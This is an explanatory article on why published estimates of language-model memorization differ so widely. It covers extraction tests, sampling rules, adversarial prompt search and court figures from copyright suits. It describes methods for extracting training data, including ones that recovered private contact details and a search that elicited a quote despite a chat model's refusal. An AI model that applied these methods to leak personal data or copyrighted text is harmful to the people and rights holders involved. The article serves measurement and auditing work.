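# Why estimates of how much language models memorize differ so widely

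## What an estimate of memorization counts

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns by predicting text in a training corpus that can run to trillions of words. Most of what it learns from any one document is general, such as grammar, common phrases and facts that many documents share. Training adjusts numbers in the model called weights, or parameters, and some passages affect them strongly enough that the model can reproduce those passages word for word. Researchers call this memorization. They first studied it mainly as a privacy problem, but it has since become a copyright problem as well. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending suits over generative AI, and in some of them how much a model has memorized matters a good deal.

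Published estimates differ widely. At the low end, OpenAI reported 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to a court brief summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). At the high end, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code*, though the same paper reports a figure below 1% for another model tested on Wikipedia. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, estimated a minimum for an entire training corpus. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorization in bits.

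| Estimate | Source | What it is a fraction or an amount of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00012% | PayAuthors | Verbatim reproductions per ChatGPT conversation, in a sample of 20 million |
| 0.74% | Cooper and colleagues | Share of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data whose next 50 tokens OLMo 2 32B reproduced exactly |
| At least 1% | Carlini and colleagues | Share of The Pile, an 825-gigabyte public corpus, that the model GPT-J reproduces when prompted with the text that comes before |
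| 3.6 bits per parameter | Morris and colleagues | Storage capacity of small models trained on random strings; an amount, with no corpus as denominator |
| 68.5% | Cooper and colleagues | Share of the characters of *The Da Vinci Code* in passages to which Llama 3.1 70B gives a higher probability than to anything in a comparable book it never saw |

All five can be true together. To see why, one needs to know how a model produces text in the first place.

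### From tokens to the probability of a passage

A model reads and writes in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Studies of memorization repeatedly use a length of fifty tokens. That is about 37 words according to Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, but only about 25 words in The Pile, a dataset that contains computer code as well as prose.

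Given a prompt, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The dog barked at the", to borrow an example from Lemley and Cooper, "cat" may get a higher probability than "moon". The software running the model picks one token, appends it to the text, and has the model compute a fresh set of probabilities. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

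P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the passage's first token given the prompt, p₂ that of the second token given the prompt and the first, and so on to the last. The product is the passage's generation probability, the chance that a single attempt yields exactly that text. It shrinks quickly with length. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 99%, the passage appears in about 60% of attempts. At 90% per token it appears about once in 200 attempts, and at 50% about once in a quadrillion. A model that reliably generates a 50-token passage must therefore give nearly every token a probability close to 100%.

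The software also needs a rule for picking each token, and this rule can change while the model's weights stay the same. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so a prompt always gives the same output and no other passage can appear. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens (often 40), rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws one at random using those probabilities, so the same prompt can give different outputs on different runs.

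Finally, an estimate depends on whether the tester has a base model or a deployed system. A base model has learned only to continue text. If it is also open-weight, anyone can download its parameters, choose a decoding rule and compute generation probabilities directly. A deployed system, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, contains a model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, often along with software that screens prompts or outputs. Lemley and Cooper note that such a system may never return a text that the model inside it has memorized.

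### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it presented long, nearly exact copies of its articles that GPT-4 had produced when prompted with their opening text. OpenAI replied that such prompting was misuse and not typical of its users. The economist Tyler Cowen went further and compared the model to a toothpick, on which you can find any article by measuring at just the right point and converting the number into letters. On that view, the copy comes from the person who writes the prompt.

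Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that both sides were talking past each other because they had not defined their terms, and offer definitions. A model has memorized a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece can be reconstructed from the model by any means. Memorization happens during training, before any user types a prompt. Extraction occurs when a user sets out to make the model generate such a copy and succeeds. Regurgitation occurs when the model generates such a copy, whatever the user intended. Every extraction is therefore also a regurgitation, but a newspaper paragraph generated in reply to an innocent question is only a regurgitation. Cooper and Grimmelmann observe that the *Times* complaint alleges regurgitation but does not specify whether the people writing the prompts wanted copies.

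They answer the toothpick example by saying that a model is much more likely to produce some texts than others, and that its training determines which. That seems right for the newspaper's examples. The instructions for reading a toothpick have to contain the whole article, because the toothpick contributes nothing, whereas a prompt with the article's opening does not contain the hundreds of words that follow.

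Cowen's objection does hold where the prompt supplies the text. Cooper gives the example of a user who types "Repeat after me" and the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Any competent chatbot will repeat the sentence, whether or not it has memorized the book. Morris and colleagues add that a model that can do arithmetic can complete a sum that wasn't in its training data. So an output that matches the training data is evidence of memorization only to the extent that neither the prompt nor general skill at predicting language explains it.

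Researchers define memorization in different ways. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), compares several definitions. "Discoverable" memorization means that the model continues a training passage exactly when given its true opening. "Extractable" memorization requires a prompt that someone could construct without access to the training data. "Counterfactual" memorization depends on how a model's predictions for a text change when the text is left out of training. A passage can easily be discoverable without being extractable, so two papers may report different amounts of memorization in the same model and both be correct.

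### Why a failed extraction does not show absence

Nobody can yet locate a given paragraph in a model's weights, so researchers mostly infer memorization from outputs. If a model reproduces a long passage that the prompt did not supply, that is strong evidence that the passage is stored in the weights, but failure to elicit a copy is only weak evidence that it is not.

Lemley and Cooper report that a short snippet from the opening of the first *Harry Potter* novel was enough to make Llama 3.1 70B generate nearly the whole book. They then tried the same approach on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. Prompts of various lengths produced fluent noir narration but no near-verbatim text. The output did name the hero, whom the prompt had not mentioned, so the model had clearly learned something about the book, but the experiment could not establish whether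 it had memorized any of the sentences.

A test can fail to extract a memorized passage for several reasons. The tester may have supplied too little of the preceding text, or used greedy decoding, which misses the passage if the true next token ranks second at even one step. In a deployed system, a filter may have removed the copy before anyone saw it. The probability of generating the passage may also be well above that of an unseen text but still too low for the tester to see a copy. This last case is common in *The Da Vinci Code*. Cooper and colleagues count 68.5% of the book as memorized, but only 12.3% of it would be nearly certain to appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts per passage. Estimates from extraction are therefore best read as minimums, provided that the test does not also count text the model could have guessed.

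### The parts of an estimate

Cooper and colleagues break every extraction procedure into five parts: a model, a rule for choosing prompts, a way of sampling outputs, a score for each text, and a rule for how high the score must be to count as a hit. To turn hits into a percentage, the tester also needs a set of texts as the denominator.

The most common procedure is the prefix-completion test, also called discoverable extraction. The tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, prompts the model with the prefix, and checks whether the model produces the suffix. In the version that Carlini and colleagues used, sampling is greedy and the output must match all 50 tokens of the suffix, with no partial credit. These settings are mostly sensible choices, but the definition of memorization doesn't dictate them, and another tester may choose differently. Lemley and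 Cooper raise the same objection to the often-repeated range of 0.1% to 10% of training sequences, which averages over particular procedures, models and datasets rather than describing language models in general.

The rule for what counts as a hit can greatly change an estimate on its own. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reports that in the copyright litigation over Copilot, Microsoft told the court that 59,545 of 8.2 million chat logs shared at least 16 words with the plaintiffs' news content. Only 24 responses met a stricter test. The first count is about 2,500 times the second, though both come from the same conversations.

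### One corpus of 1,000 passages

An invented example lets us change one part of the estimate at a time. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 passages of 100 tokens each from longer documents in a corpus, and a base model has been trained on all of them. The tester prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of each passage and decodes greedily. The score is the number of suffix tokens the model gets right before its first mistake, and a passage is a hit if its score reaches 50. Ten passages are hits, so the tester reports a memorization rate of 1%.

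| Part changed | New setting | Hits | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As above | 10 of 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Model | A larger model, trained on the same corpus | 25 of 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Prompts | The 450 tokens before the suffix, instead of 50 | 22 of 1,000 | 2.2% |
| Sampling | 100 top-k draws per prefix, keeping the best | 30 of 1,000 | 3.0% |
| Score | Differences in capitals, punctuation and spelling no longer count as mistakes | 14 of 1,000 | 1.4% |
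| Rule for a hit | A score of 10 is enough | 80 of 1,000 | 8.0% |
| Set of texts | Only the 40 passages that occur most often in the corpus | 10 of 40 | 25.0% |

The sampling row follows from the generation probabilities. Suppose that under top-k sampling the ten original hits have a probability of 60% each, and another 20 passages have 5% each. Greedy decoding misses those 20 because somewhere in each suffix a wrong token is slightly more probable than the right one. A passage with generation probability p appears at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.05 and n = 100 that is 99.4%, so the tester can expect to see nearly all 30. But with one draw per prefix, the expected number of hits is 10 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.05, or 7. Random sampling can therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on the query budget (the number of attempts the tester allows).

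The 8% is the most doubtful figure. A run of ten tokens may be just a stock phrase, which a good model would complete without having seen the passage, so some of the 70 extra hits may not be memorization. The hits behind the 25% are all genuine, but that figure is the rate for the most repeated passages, and anyone who quotes it as the rate for the whole corpus overstates memorization by a factor of 25. A tester who picked a single famous document with hits in eight of its ten passages could report 80%.

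Only the second row of the table involves different weights. If a developer put the original model inside a chatbot with a filter that blocks long copies, the same test would find 0 of 1,000, even though the ten passages would be as memorized as before.

Real estimates usually differ in several parts at once. The Wikipedia and Pile figures are fairly similar, since both come from prefix-completion tests with greedy decoding and exact 50-token suffixes, and they differ mainly in the model and the texts. The ChatGPT and *Da Vinci Code* figures have almost nothing in common. For the first, OpenAI's expert looked for copies in a deployed system's replies to its users. For the second, researchers fed an open-weight model the true text of one novel, window by window, and computed probabilities without needing a copy to appear in the output. The second percentage is more than half a million times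 the first, but that ratio is meaningless because the first counts conversations and the second counts characters in a book.

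## How much of the text the tester supplies

A tester who has the text will usually find more memorization than one who doesn't. Someone who knows nothing about the training data can only let the model write and look for copies in the output. Someone with a copy of an article can type its first paragraph, or its first ten, and see whether the model continues correctly. A tester who has the whole text can also use software to search for any string of tokens, readable or not, that makes the model produce it.

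| What the tester has | What the model gets as a prompt | Who is in this position |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | Nothing, or a few words of unrelated text | A stranger looking for private data |
| One text, or part of it | Its true prefix, short or long | A newspaper or novelist testing their own work |
| The training corpus | True prefixes of passages drawn at random | The developer, or anyone if the corpus is public |
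| The complete target and the model's weights | A prompt found by automated search | An expert auditing an open-weight model, or a developer checking that it has removed a text |

Only a tester who has the training corpus can sample passages from it at random and report what percentage of it a model memorized. A novelist without the corpus can still measure how much of their own novel the model memorized.

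### Free generation

GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI published the model but not the pages. To test how much of the training text an outsider could extract, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. A third of the samples had no prompt. Another third also had no prompt, but the team made the sampling much more random over the first 20 tokens to vary the openings. For the rest, the prompt was a snippet of 5 to 10 tokens from web pages the team had collected itself.

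The team could not check 600,000 samples by hand, so it ranked them. Ranking by the probability GPT-2 gave each sample worked badly, because models also give high probability to one sentence repeated over and over. The team got better results by looking for samples that GPT-2 predicted easily but another program, such as a smaller version of GPT-2 or the file compressor zlib, did not. It ranked each of three batches in six ways, which made 18 lists. It then took 100 samples from the top 1,000 of each list, favouring the highest-ranked, which gave 1,800 candidates.

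One of the authors then searched the web for each candidate and counted it as memorized if a substantial part matched a page exactly. OpenAI also checked the candidates against the training data. About a third of the candidates, 604 different samples, counted as memorized. The best list yielded 67 memorized samples out of 100, and the worst yielded 3. Many of the samples were licences or news headlines, but 16 contained contact details of private individuals.

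That third measures how well the ranking found memorized samples. It doesn't measure how often GPT-2 copies, since nobody read the other 598,200 samples, and it is even less informative about the share of the training data that GPT-2 memorized. Later papers still converted the count of 604 memorized samples into such a share. Carlini and colleagues (2022) estimated 0.00000015% of the training set, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, estimated about 0.00001%, almost 70 times as much. Counting the full length of all 604 samples, at roughly four characters per token, would give about 0.0015%. These estimates are of little use except as lower bounds.

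Short prompts also failed to draw out much of what GPT-2 had memorized. The model wrote the first 25 digits of pi correctly when given "3.14159", and the first 799 when given "pi is 3.14159". The team had found 273 of the memorized samples by prompting with web snippets, but none came back reliably when the team used the same snippet again. Nearly all of them came back with high probability when the team supplied all the text before the memorized part.

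### True prefixes from a public corpus

By 2022 researchers could do this on a large scale, because the GPT-Neo family of models was open and its training corpus, The Pile, was public. The largest model in the family, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters. Carlini and colleagues calculated that testing every passage in The Pile would take over 30 years on one graphics processor, so they drew two samples instead.

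Every passage had the same chance of selection in the first sample, so it contained hardly any heavily repeated text. The researchers therefore built the second sample by number of repetitions. For each length from 50 to 500 tokens, they took 1,000 sequences from each band of repetition counts, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861 occurrences in The Pile. This sample has about 500,000 sequences, and repeated text is far more common in it than in The Pile.

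The estimate that GPT-J reproduces at least 1% of The Pile comes from the uniform sample. When prompted with the first 950 tokens of a 1,000-token sequence, GPT-J produced the last 50 tokens 7% of the time. GPT-2, which was not trained on The Pile, did so 2% of the time, and its successes in this study were mostly text such as number sequences and stock phrases. The researchers therefore counted only what GPT-J could reproduce and GPT-2 could not. The gap at that prompt length is five percentage points, so 1% is a conservative lower bound.

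The paper's best-known findings are its trends, and these come from the second sample, where the slopes mean more than the levels. A model with ten times as many parameters completed 19 percentage points more of the sequences. Better guessing doesn't explain this: a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the sequences, and a GPT-2 model of similar size completed 6%. Repetition mattered at least as much. Models rarely reproduced text that occurs only a few times in The Pile, but the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, given 150 tokens of context, reproduced 53.6% of the sequences that occur 100 times. (These are texts that happened to recur. Experiments in which researchers set the number of copies themselves are better evidence of cause.)

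The trend with size holds within a family of models but can fail badly between families. Meta trained its OPT models on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with The Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT reproduced a smaller share of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether the careful curation or the different mix of data was responsible.

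### What a stranger misses

Free generation had recovered perhaps 0.00001% of a training set, while prompting with prefixes taken from the training data had recovered about 1%. Either these prefixes are far better at eliciting copies, or free generation had been producing copies all along that outside testers could not recognise.

Nasr and colleagues distinguished between the two explanations by using models with public training data. They prompted each of nine models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, collected a billion tokens of output, and had software look up every 50-token stretch in the training corpus. Only the checking required knowledge of that corpus. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the tokens belonged to a verbatim copy, and GPT-J alone produced 591,475 different memorized strings of 50 tokens, compared with the 604 samples from GPT-2. The earlier figure was therefore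 low mostly because people had done the checking by hand.

Neither number converts into a share of the training data. The percentages are shares of the output, so a model that wrote the same licence a thousand times would score high while revealing very little of its training data. Counting distinct strings avoids this problem, but the count depends on when the tester stops. In the first billion tokens, GPT-J produced 811,384 distinct memorized strings, fewer than the smaller Pythia 1.4B. Pythia then began to repeat itself, and GPT-J overtook it. After 500 billion tokens, GPT-J had produced over 30 million.

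Nasr and colleagues examined the remaining gap using passages for which the 2022 study had already published GPT-J's results with true prefixes. They checked which of these passages also appeared in several hundred billion tokens of free generation.

| | Free generation found it | Free generation missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **True prefix found it** | 1,799 | 3,211 |
| **True prefix missed it** | 618 | 11,019 |

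Prompting with true prefixes extracted 30.1% of these passages, and free generation extracted 14.5%. Both percentages describe this test set, and the share for The Pile as a whole is much lower. Free generation produced a little over a third of the passages that true prefixes extracted.

The remaining gap is about what we would expect from how models generate text. Someone who doesn't supply the prefix sees a passage only if the model first writes text that leads into it, so the chance of seeing the passage is the chance that the model writes the prefix multiplied by the chance that it then continues correctly. Suppose GPT-J always produces a certain suffix when given the prefix, but would write that prefix unprompted only once in a trillion attempts. A prefix-completion test counts the passage as memorized, but someone who doesn't supply the prefix will practically never see it.

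More surprisingly, the prefix test missed 618 passages that the other method found, or 11% of everything that either method found. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it missed them because it used greedy decoding. Whatever the reason, the prefix test isn't a strict upper limit on what a stranger can extract, though *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites work that assumes it is.

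### Longer prefixes and partial knowledge

On the sample weighted towards repeated text, GPT-J completed 33% of the suffixes after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. A tester who stopped at 50 tokens would therefore have missed about half of the suffixes that the same model completed after 450. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that an attacker without the exact text will often fail, and that a company could reduce the risk further by limiting prompt length. But they warned that an auditor without the training data will fail too, and may wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

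Studies don't use a standard prefix length. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that one earlier group used prefixes of 32 tokens, while the 2022 study used 50 to 500.

For prose, a longer prefix seems to reveal existing memorization rather than give a good model enough information to work out the rest. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports tests on whole books with prefixes of increasing length. For books in the training data, the share of the text that the test could extract rose with prefix length and then began to level off. For *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel that was not in the training data, the share was 0% at every length. Even the longest prefixes extracted very little from some books that Llama 3.1 70B did train on.

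A longer prompt makes less difference when the suffix is short and common. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) compares 50-token suffixes with four-token names, such as "United States of America". It finds that longer prompts reveal many more memorized 50-token suffixes but have less effect for the names, which a model can produce without a specific prompt. In *Shared Path* (2025), multilingual models also mostly showed higher memorization rates with longer prompts (35, 85 and 135 tokens), but the suffixes were only 15 tokens long, so some of the increase may reflect better guessing.

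In practice, a model rarely receives a prefix alone. A chatbot that looks things up, for example, may put a retrieved document before the user's words. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested the effect of such documents on three open-weight models, using 50,000 random web passages and prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens. They computed the probability of each 32-token suffix with the prefix alone, with a related document before it, and with an unrelated document before it. They counted a suffix as extractable if its probability was above about one in nine million. This threshold is low enough that some suffixes may have passed because they were predictable rather than memorized, so the changes between conditions are more informative than the totals. Adding a document moved more suffixes below the threshold than above it, but nearly all the suffixes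 that crossed had started close to it. The document had less effect when the prefix was longer. Testing with the prefix alone therefore measures strongly memorized text fairly well but is unreliable for borderline cases.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) poses the most serious challenge to the rule that longer prefixes find more memorized text. Xu and colleagues trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on web pages mixed with old books, and inserted some book excerpts up to 128 times. Each excerpt filled the model's entire context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. Given the first 50 tokens of an excerpt, the largest model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens exactly for 248 of 500 excerpts that it had seen 128 times. In the smaller models, longer prefixes from the same starting point made recall worse. When the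 prefix began 64 or 128 tokens further in, recall dropped sharply, and longer prefixes then recovered only part of the loss.

Xu and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on the first tokens of the window to retrieve a memorized text. Their set-up may exaggerate the effect, because every copy of an excerpt started at the same place in the window, whereas copies of a real book or article often start at different places. Still, a publisher who tests only the openings of its articles, or only passages from the middle, could get an estimate that is too high or too low, and trying several starting points takes little extra work.

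All these tests assume that the tester can quote the training text exactly. A newspaper can do this with its own articles, but someone trying to extract private data often can't. *Fragments to Facts* (2025) objects that the standard tests require the complete target in its original order, and studies an attacker who has only fragments of it. Someone who knows a few facts about a patient but has never seen the medical record falls between the stranger and the rights holder, and neither of their tests describes that person's chances well. Even an attacker who has a true prefix must work out which of the model's various continuations is the real one, as *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes the task, whereas a rights holder can compare them with the original.

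### Prompts found by search

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, give up on true prefixes altogether. They ask how short a prompt can be and still make the model output a given text exactly. Their measure, the adversarial compression ratio, is

ACR = (number of tokens in the target) ÷ (number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it under greedy decoding)

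Text counts as memorized if the ratio is above 1, on the reasoning that whatever the prompt didn't supply must have come from the weights. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so a program searches for a short one that produces the text. It starts with five random tokens and keeps adjusting them to make the target more probable. If the model produces the target, the program tries again with one token fewer, and if not, with five more. The resulting prompts usually look like gibberish. Because the search may miss a shorter prompt, the ratio it reports can be too low but not too high.

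This test is hard to evade. When Schwarzschild and colleagues told a chat version of Llama 2 not to give famous quotes, it refused, so a prefix-completion test would have missed the memorization. The search still found a prompt that made the model produce the quote, with nearly as few tokens as before. The results on different kinds of text also look sensible. By this measure, a Pythia model had memorized almost half of a set of famous quotes, some sentences from Wikipedia, and no random strings or sentences from news articles published after its training.

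The search uses the target text and keeps whatever prompt works, so the prompt may carry information about the target. Cooper and colleagues point to an obvious case among the original paper's examples, in which the four-token prompt "urgesTOBE quote!" elicits the twelve tokens of "To be or not to be, that is the question." The ratio is 3, but the prompt contains the opening words. They suggest penalizing prompts that reuse words from the target, which would catch cases like this.

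It would not catch information in other forms, and a prompt can hold a lot of it. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each prompt token can carry up to 15 bits. Ordinary prose is much more predictable, so it carries fewer bits per token. If a model needs about 4 bits per token to single out the right continuation, a 20-token sentence takes about 80 bits, and six well-chosen prompt tokens could in principle specify it even if the model had never seen it. As with Cowen's toothpick, though to a lesser degree, the person who writes the prompt would be supplying part of the information. Real models are far less efficient at decoding gibberish, so we need experiments to find out whether the problem matters.

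The failure to compress random strings doesn't settle the question, because each token of a random string carries as much information as a token of the prompt, which leaves no room for a shorter prompt. The news sentences are a better check, and the Pythia models passed it. But Cooper and colleagues, using a somewhat looser criterion for success, found a 22-token prompt that made Llama 2 produce a 23-token sentence that a basketball player spoke long after the model's training ended.

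This also makes the method's results on unlearning, the attempt to remove a text from a trained model, harder to interpret. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 from which other researchers had tried to remove *Harry Potter*, and found nearly as much of the tested text compressible as before. They conclude that the text is still in the weights. They may well be right, and other evidence supports them, such as the model still answering questions about the books correctly in Russian. But the ratio would also hardly change if the prompt had been supplying much of the text all along.

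## How outputs are sampled and matched

After choosing a prompt, the tester decides how the model picks its tokens and how closely the output must match the training text. The usual prefix-completion test generates a single greedy output and counts only exact matches, so it can miss a passage that the same model would reproduce for an ordinary user within a few attempts.

### How one token can hide a passage

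In one example, Hayes and colleagues prompted Pythia 12B, an open model trained on The Pile, with the first 50 tokens of a training passage and compared its greedy output with the next 50. The model gave the correct token the highest probability at each of the first 36 positions, but at the 37th the correct token ranked second. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong token, and the rest of the output diverged from the original, so the standard test counts the passage as not extracted.

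The correct token ranked first at every position in the suffix except the 37th. Once the true 37th token was supplied, the remaining 13 tokens all ranked first. With top-k sampling (k = 40), the model has a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix exactly.

Greedy decoding fails here because the most probable next token may not lead to the most probable text. Suppose the wrong token has a probability of 50% and the right one 45%. The text may continue in dozens of ways after the wrong token, each of them unlikely, while the right token has one almost certain continuation. The exact copy is then the most likely output overall, but greedy decoding never produces it because it always picks the wrong token. The true suffix in the Pythia example was also more probable as a whole than the greedy output.

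### Counting attempts

A user who can regenerate a response gets more than one attempt, so Hayes and colleagues define (n, p)-discoverable extraction. A passage meets the definition if, given its true prefix, the model has a probability of p or higher of producing the exact suffix at least once in n independent attempts. The greedy test is the special case in which both n and p are 1.

The two numbers depend on each other through the passage's generation probability, written p_z. As in the invented example of 1,000 passages, the chance of at least one copy in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ, so the passage qualifies if

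1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p, which is the same as (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≤ 1 − p

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p_z) ≤ log(1 − p). Since log(1 − p_z) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − p_z)

For a passage with p_z = 0.1431 and a required certainty of 95%, the number of attempts needed is log(0.05) ÷ log(0.8569), or 19.4, which rounds up to 20. For p_z = 0.001, it is log(0.05) ÷ log(0.999), or 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995.

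| Generation probability | Average number of attempts until the first copy | Attempts for a 50% chance of a copy | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1431 | 7 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |

Hayes and colleagues don't recommend values for n and p, because the right ones depend on what could leak. An attacker looking for a phone number can check each candidate by other means, so one success among many failures may do harm. Reproducing a stock phrase hardly matters, even if the model does it on every attempt. They suggest that a developer could estimate how many attempts an attacker has the resources to make and limit queries accordingly.

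### Reading the probability from one pass

A tester can find out that a passage has a probability of 0.001 without making 2,995 attempts. The tester feeds the model the whole passage, including both prefix and suffix. At every position, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, given the true text up to that point. Software then applies the sampling rule, looks up the probability of the actual next token at each of the 50 suffix positions, and multiplies these probabilities to get p_z. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, p_z is zero if any suffix token falls outside the top 40.

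This method, known as teacher forcing, processes 100 tokens where greedy decoding processes 99, but it runs faster because the model can handle all positions at once. The tester can also reuse the stored numbers to get results for another value of k, or for a different split between prefix and suffix, without running the model again. To check the formula, Hayes and colleagues drew 1,000 outputs from Pythia 6.9B for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the copies appeared about as often as predicted. The main limitation is that the tester needs the model's probabilities, and a chatbot normally returns only text.

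### How much greedy decoding misses

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, ran both tests on 10,000 passages from each of two training corpora. They counted a passage as extractable if its exact suffix had a probability of at least 0.001. For a 50-token suffix, this threshold requires an average probability of about 87% per token, and at least 41 of the 50 tokens must be the model's first choice.

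| Model and training text | Greedy output matches exactly | Exact suffix has probability of at least 0.001 | Share of the second group that greedy decoding finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, Wikipedia | 0.25% | 0.69% | 36% |
| OLMo 2 13B, Wikipedia | 0.33% | 1.02% | 32% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Wikipedia | 0.61% | 1.61% | 38% |
| Pythia 1B, Enron emails | 0.74% | 1.92% | 39% |
| Pythia 2.8B, Enron emails | 1.81% | 3.53% | 51% |
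| Pythia 6.9B, Enron emails | 2.86% | 5.16% | 55% |
| Pythia 12B, Enron emails | 3.84% | 6.52% | 59% |

Both papers conclude that greedy decoding underestimates extraction more for larger models. The gap does grow in percentage points, from 1.2 to 2.7 for Pythia. But the proportional error shrinks for Pythia, because greedy decoding finds a larger share of the extractable passages as the model grows, and it shows no clear trend for OLMo 2. A developer who wants to correct an old greedy figure would do better to multiply it by two or three than to assume that the error grows with model size.

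Hayes and colleagues report much larger gaps on their own sample of 10,000 Enron emails. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, while top-k sampling could extract at most 9.04% with unlimited attempts. For Pythia 12B the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. These maximums mostly reflect the choice of k. About 9,000 of the 10,000 suffixes contain a token outside the 2.8B model's top 40, so sampling from the top 40 can never produce them. If the tester sampled from the full vocabulary instead, every suffix would have some chance of appearing, and the maximum would be 100% whether or not the model had memorized anything. A rate for unlimited attempts is therefore weak evidence of memorization, and a rate for a stated number of attempts is better evidence if text the model never saw has a lower rate.

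The two papers also report different greedy rates for the same models, such as 1.3% and 1.81% for Pythia 2.8B, although both used Enron emails and 50-token prefixes and suffixes. The most likely reason is that they tested different emails. If so, a difference of that size between two published estimates may reflect only the choice of test examples.

Repetition also widens the gap between the greedy and probabilistic rates. Hayes and colleagues looked for phone numbers that occur several times in The Pile and prompted Pythia 2.8B with the text before each number. Both rates rose with the number of copies, and the probabilistic rate rose faster. This fits the Pythia 12B example. Extra copies presumably raise a passage's probability long before every one of its tokens ranks first, and greedy decoding reproduces the passage only when they all do.

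Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk for a user who makes only a few attempts. A passage that greedy decoding reproduces may have only a modest probability under top-k sampling, so a user of a system that samples may not see it for some time. With Pythia 2.8B, the share of emails with an even chance of appearing was still below the greedy rate after 17 attempts per passage. The share with a 99.9% chance was still below that rate after 169 attempts, and it was close to zero with fewer than ten.

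The choice of sampling rule can change which of two models appears to memorize more. Under greedy decoding, Pythia 1B has a higher extraction rate on the Enron emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same corpus. When Hayes and colleagues compared the two with top-k sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of attempts. The choice of k also matters. A larger k spreads some probability over more tokens, which lowers the chance of a copy on the first attempt, but it also makes it possible to extract passages that a smaller k rules out. For Pythia 2.8B, k = 2 extracted more than k = 40 on a single attempt but less after many attempts.

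### Models that do not write from left to right

Everything so far assumes that a model writes one token after another. Diffusion language models, a newer type, start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, often several at once and in no fixed order. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the (n, p) definition to these models. The tester blanks out any set of tokens in a training text and asks how likely the model is to restore all of them. Because the order of filling can vary from run to run, one pass no longer gives p_z, so the tester has to average over several runs.

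The number of steps then affects how much text the model restores, as decoding rules do elsewhere. The model fills each token without seeing the others filled in the same step. Suppose it has to restore an email address in two parts. It gets the first part right 90% of the time. It gets the second right 50% of the time while the first is still blank, but 95% of the time once the first has been restored. With the same weights and prompt, it restores the whole address 45% of the time if it fills both parts at once and 86% of the time if it fills them one after the other.

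Luo and colleagues prove in general that, when the order of filling is fixed, splitting the steps more finely never lowers the chance of an exact copy. The proof assumes that more correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to restore. This is plausible but may not hold in every model, since Xu and colleagues found that recall declined with longer prefixes. Luo and colleagues' experiments agreed with the prediction. They also found that diffusion models leaked less personal information than ordinary language models when both had to complete the same prefixes. Anyone who repeats that comparison should state the number of steps, because a diffusion model run with fewer steps will appear to have memorized less.

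### What counts as a match

Exact matching gives an unambiguous result, but it rejects an output that differs from the training text by a single extra space. Researchers usually address this by counting near-verbatim matches, which requires a measure of how different two texts are.

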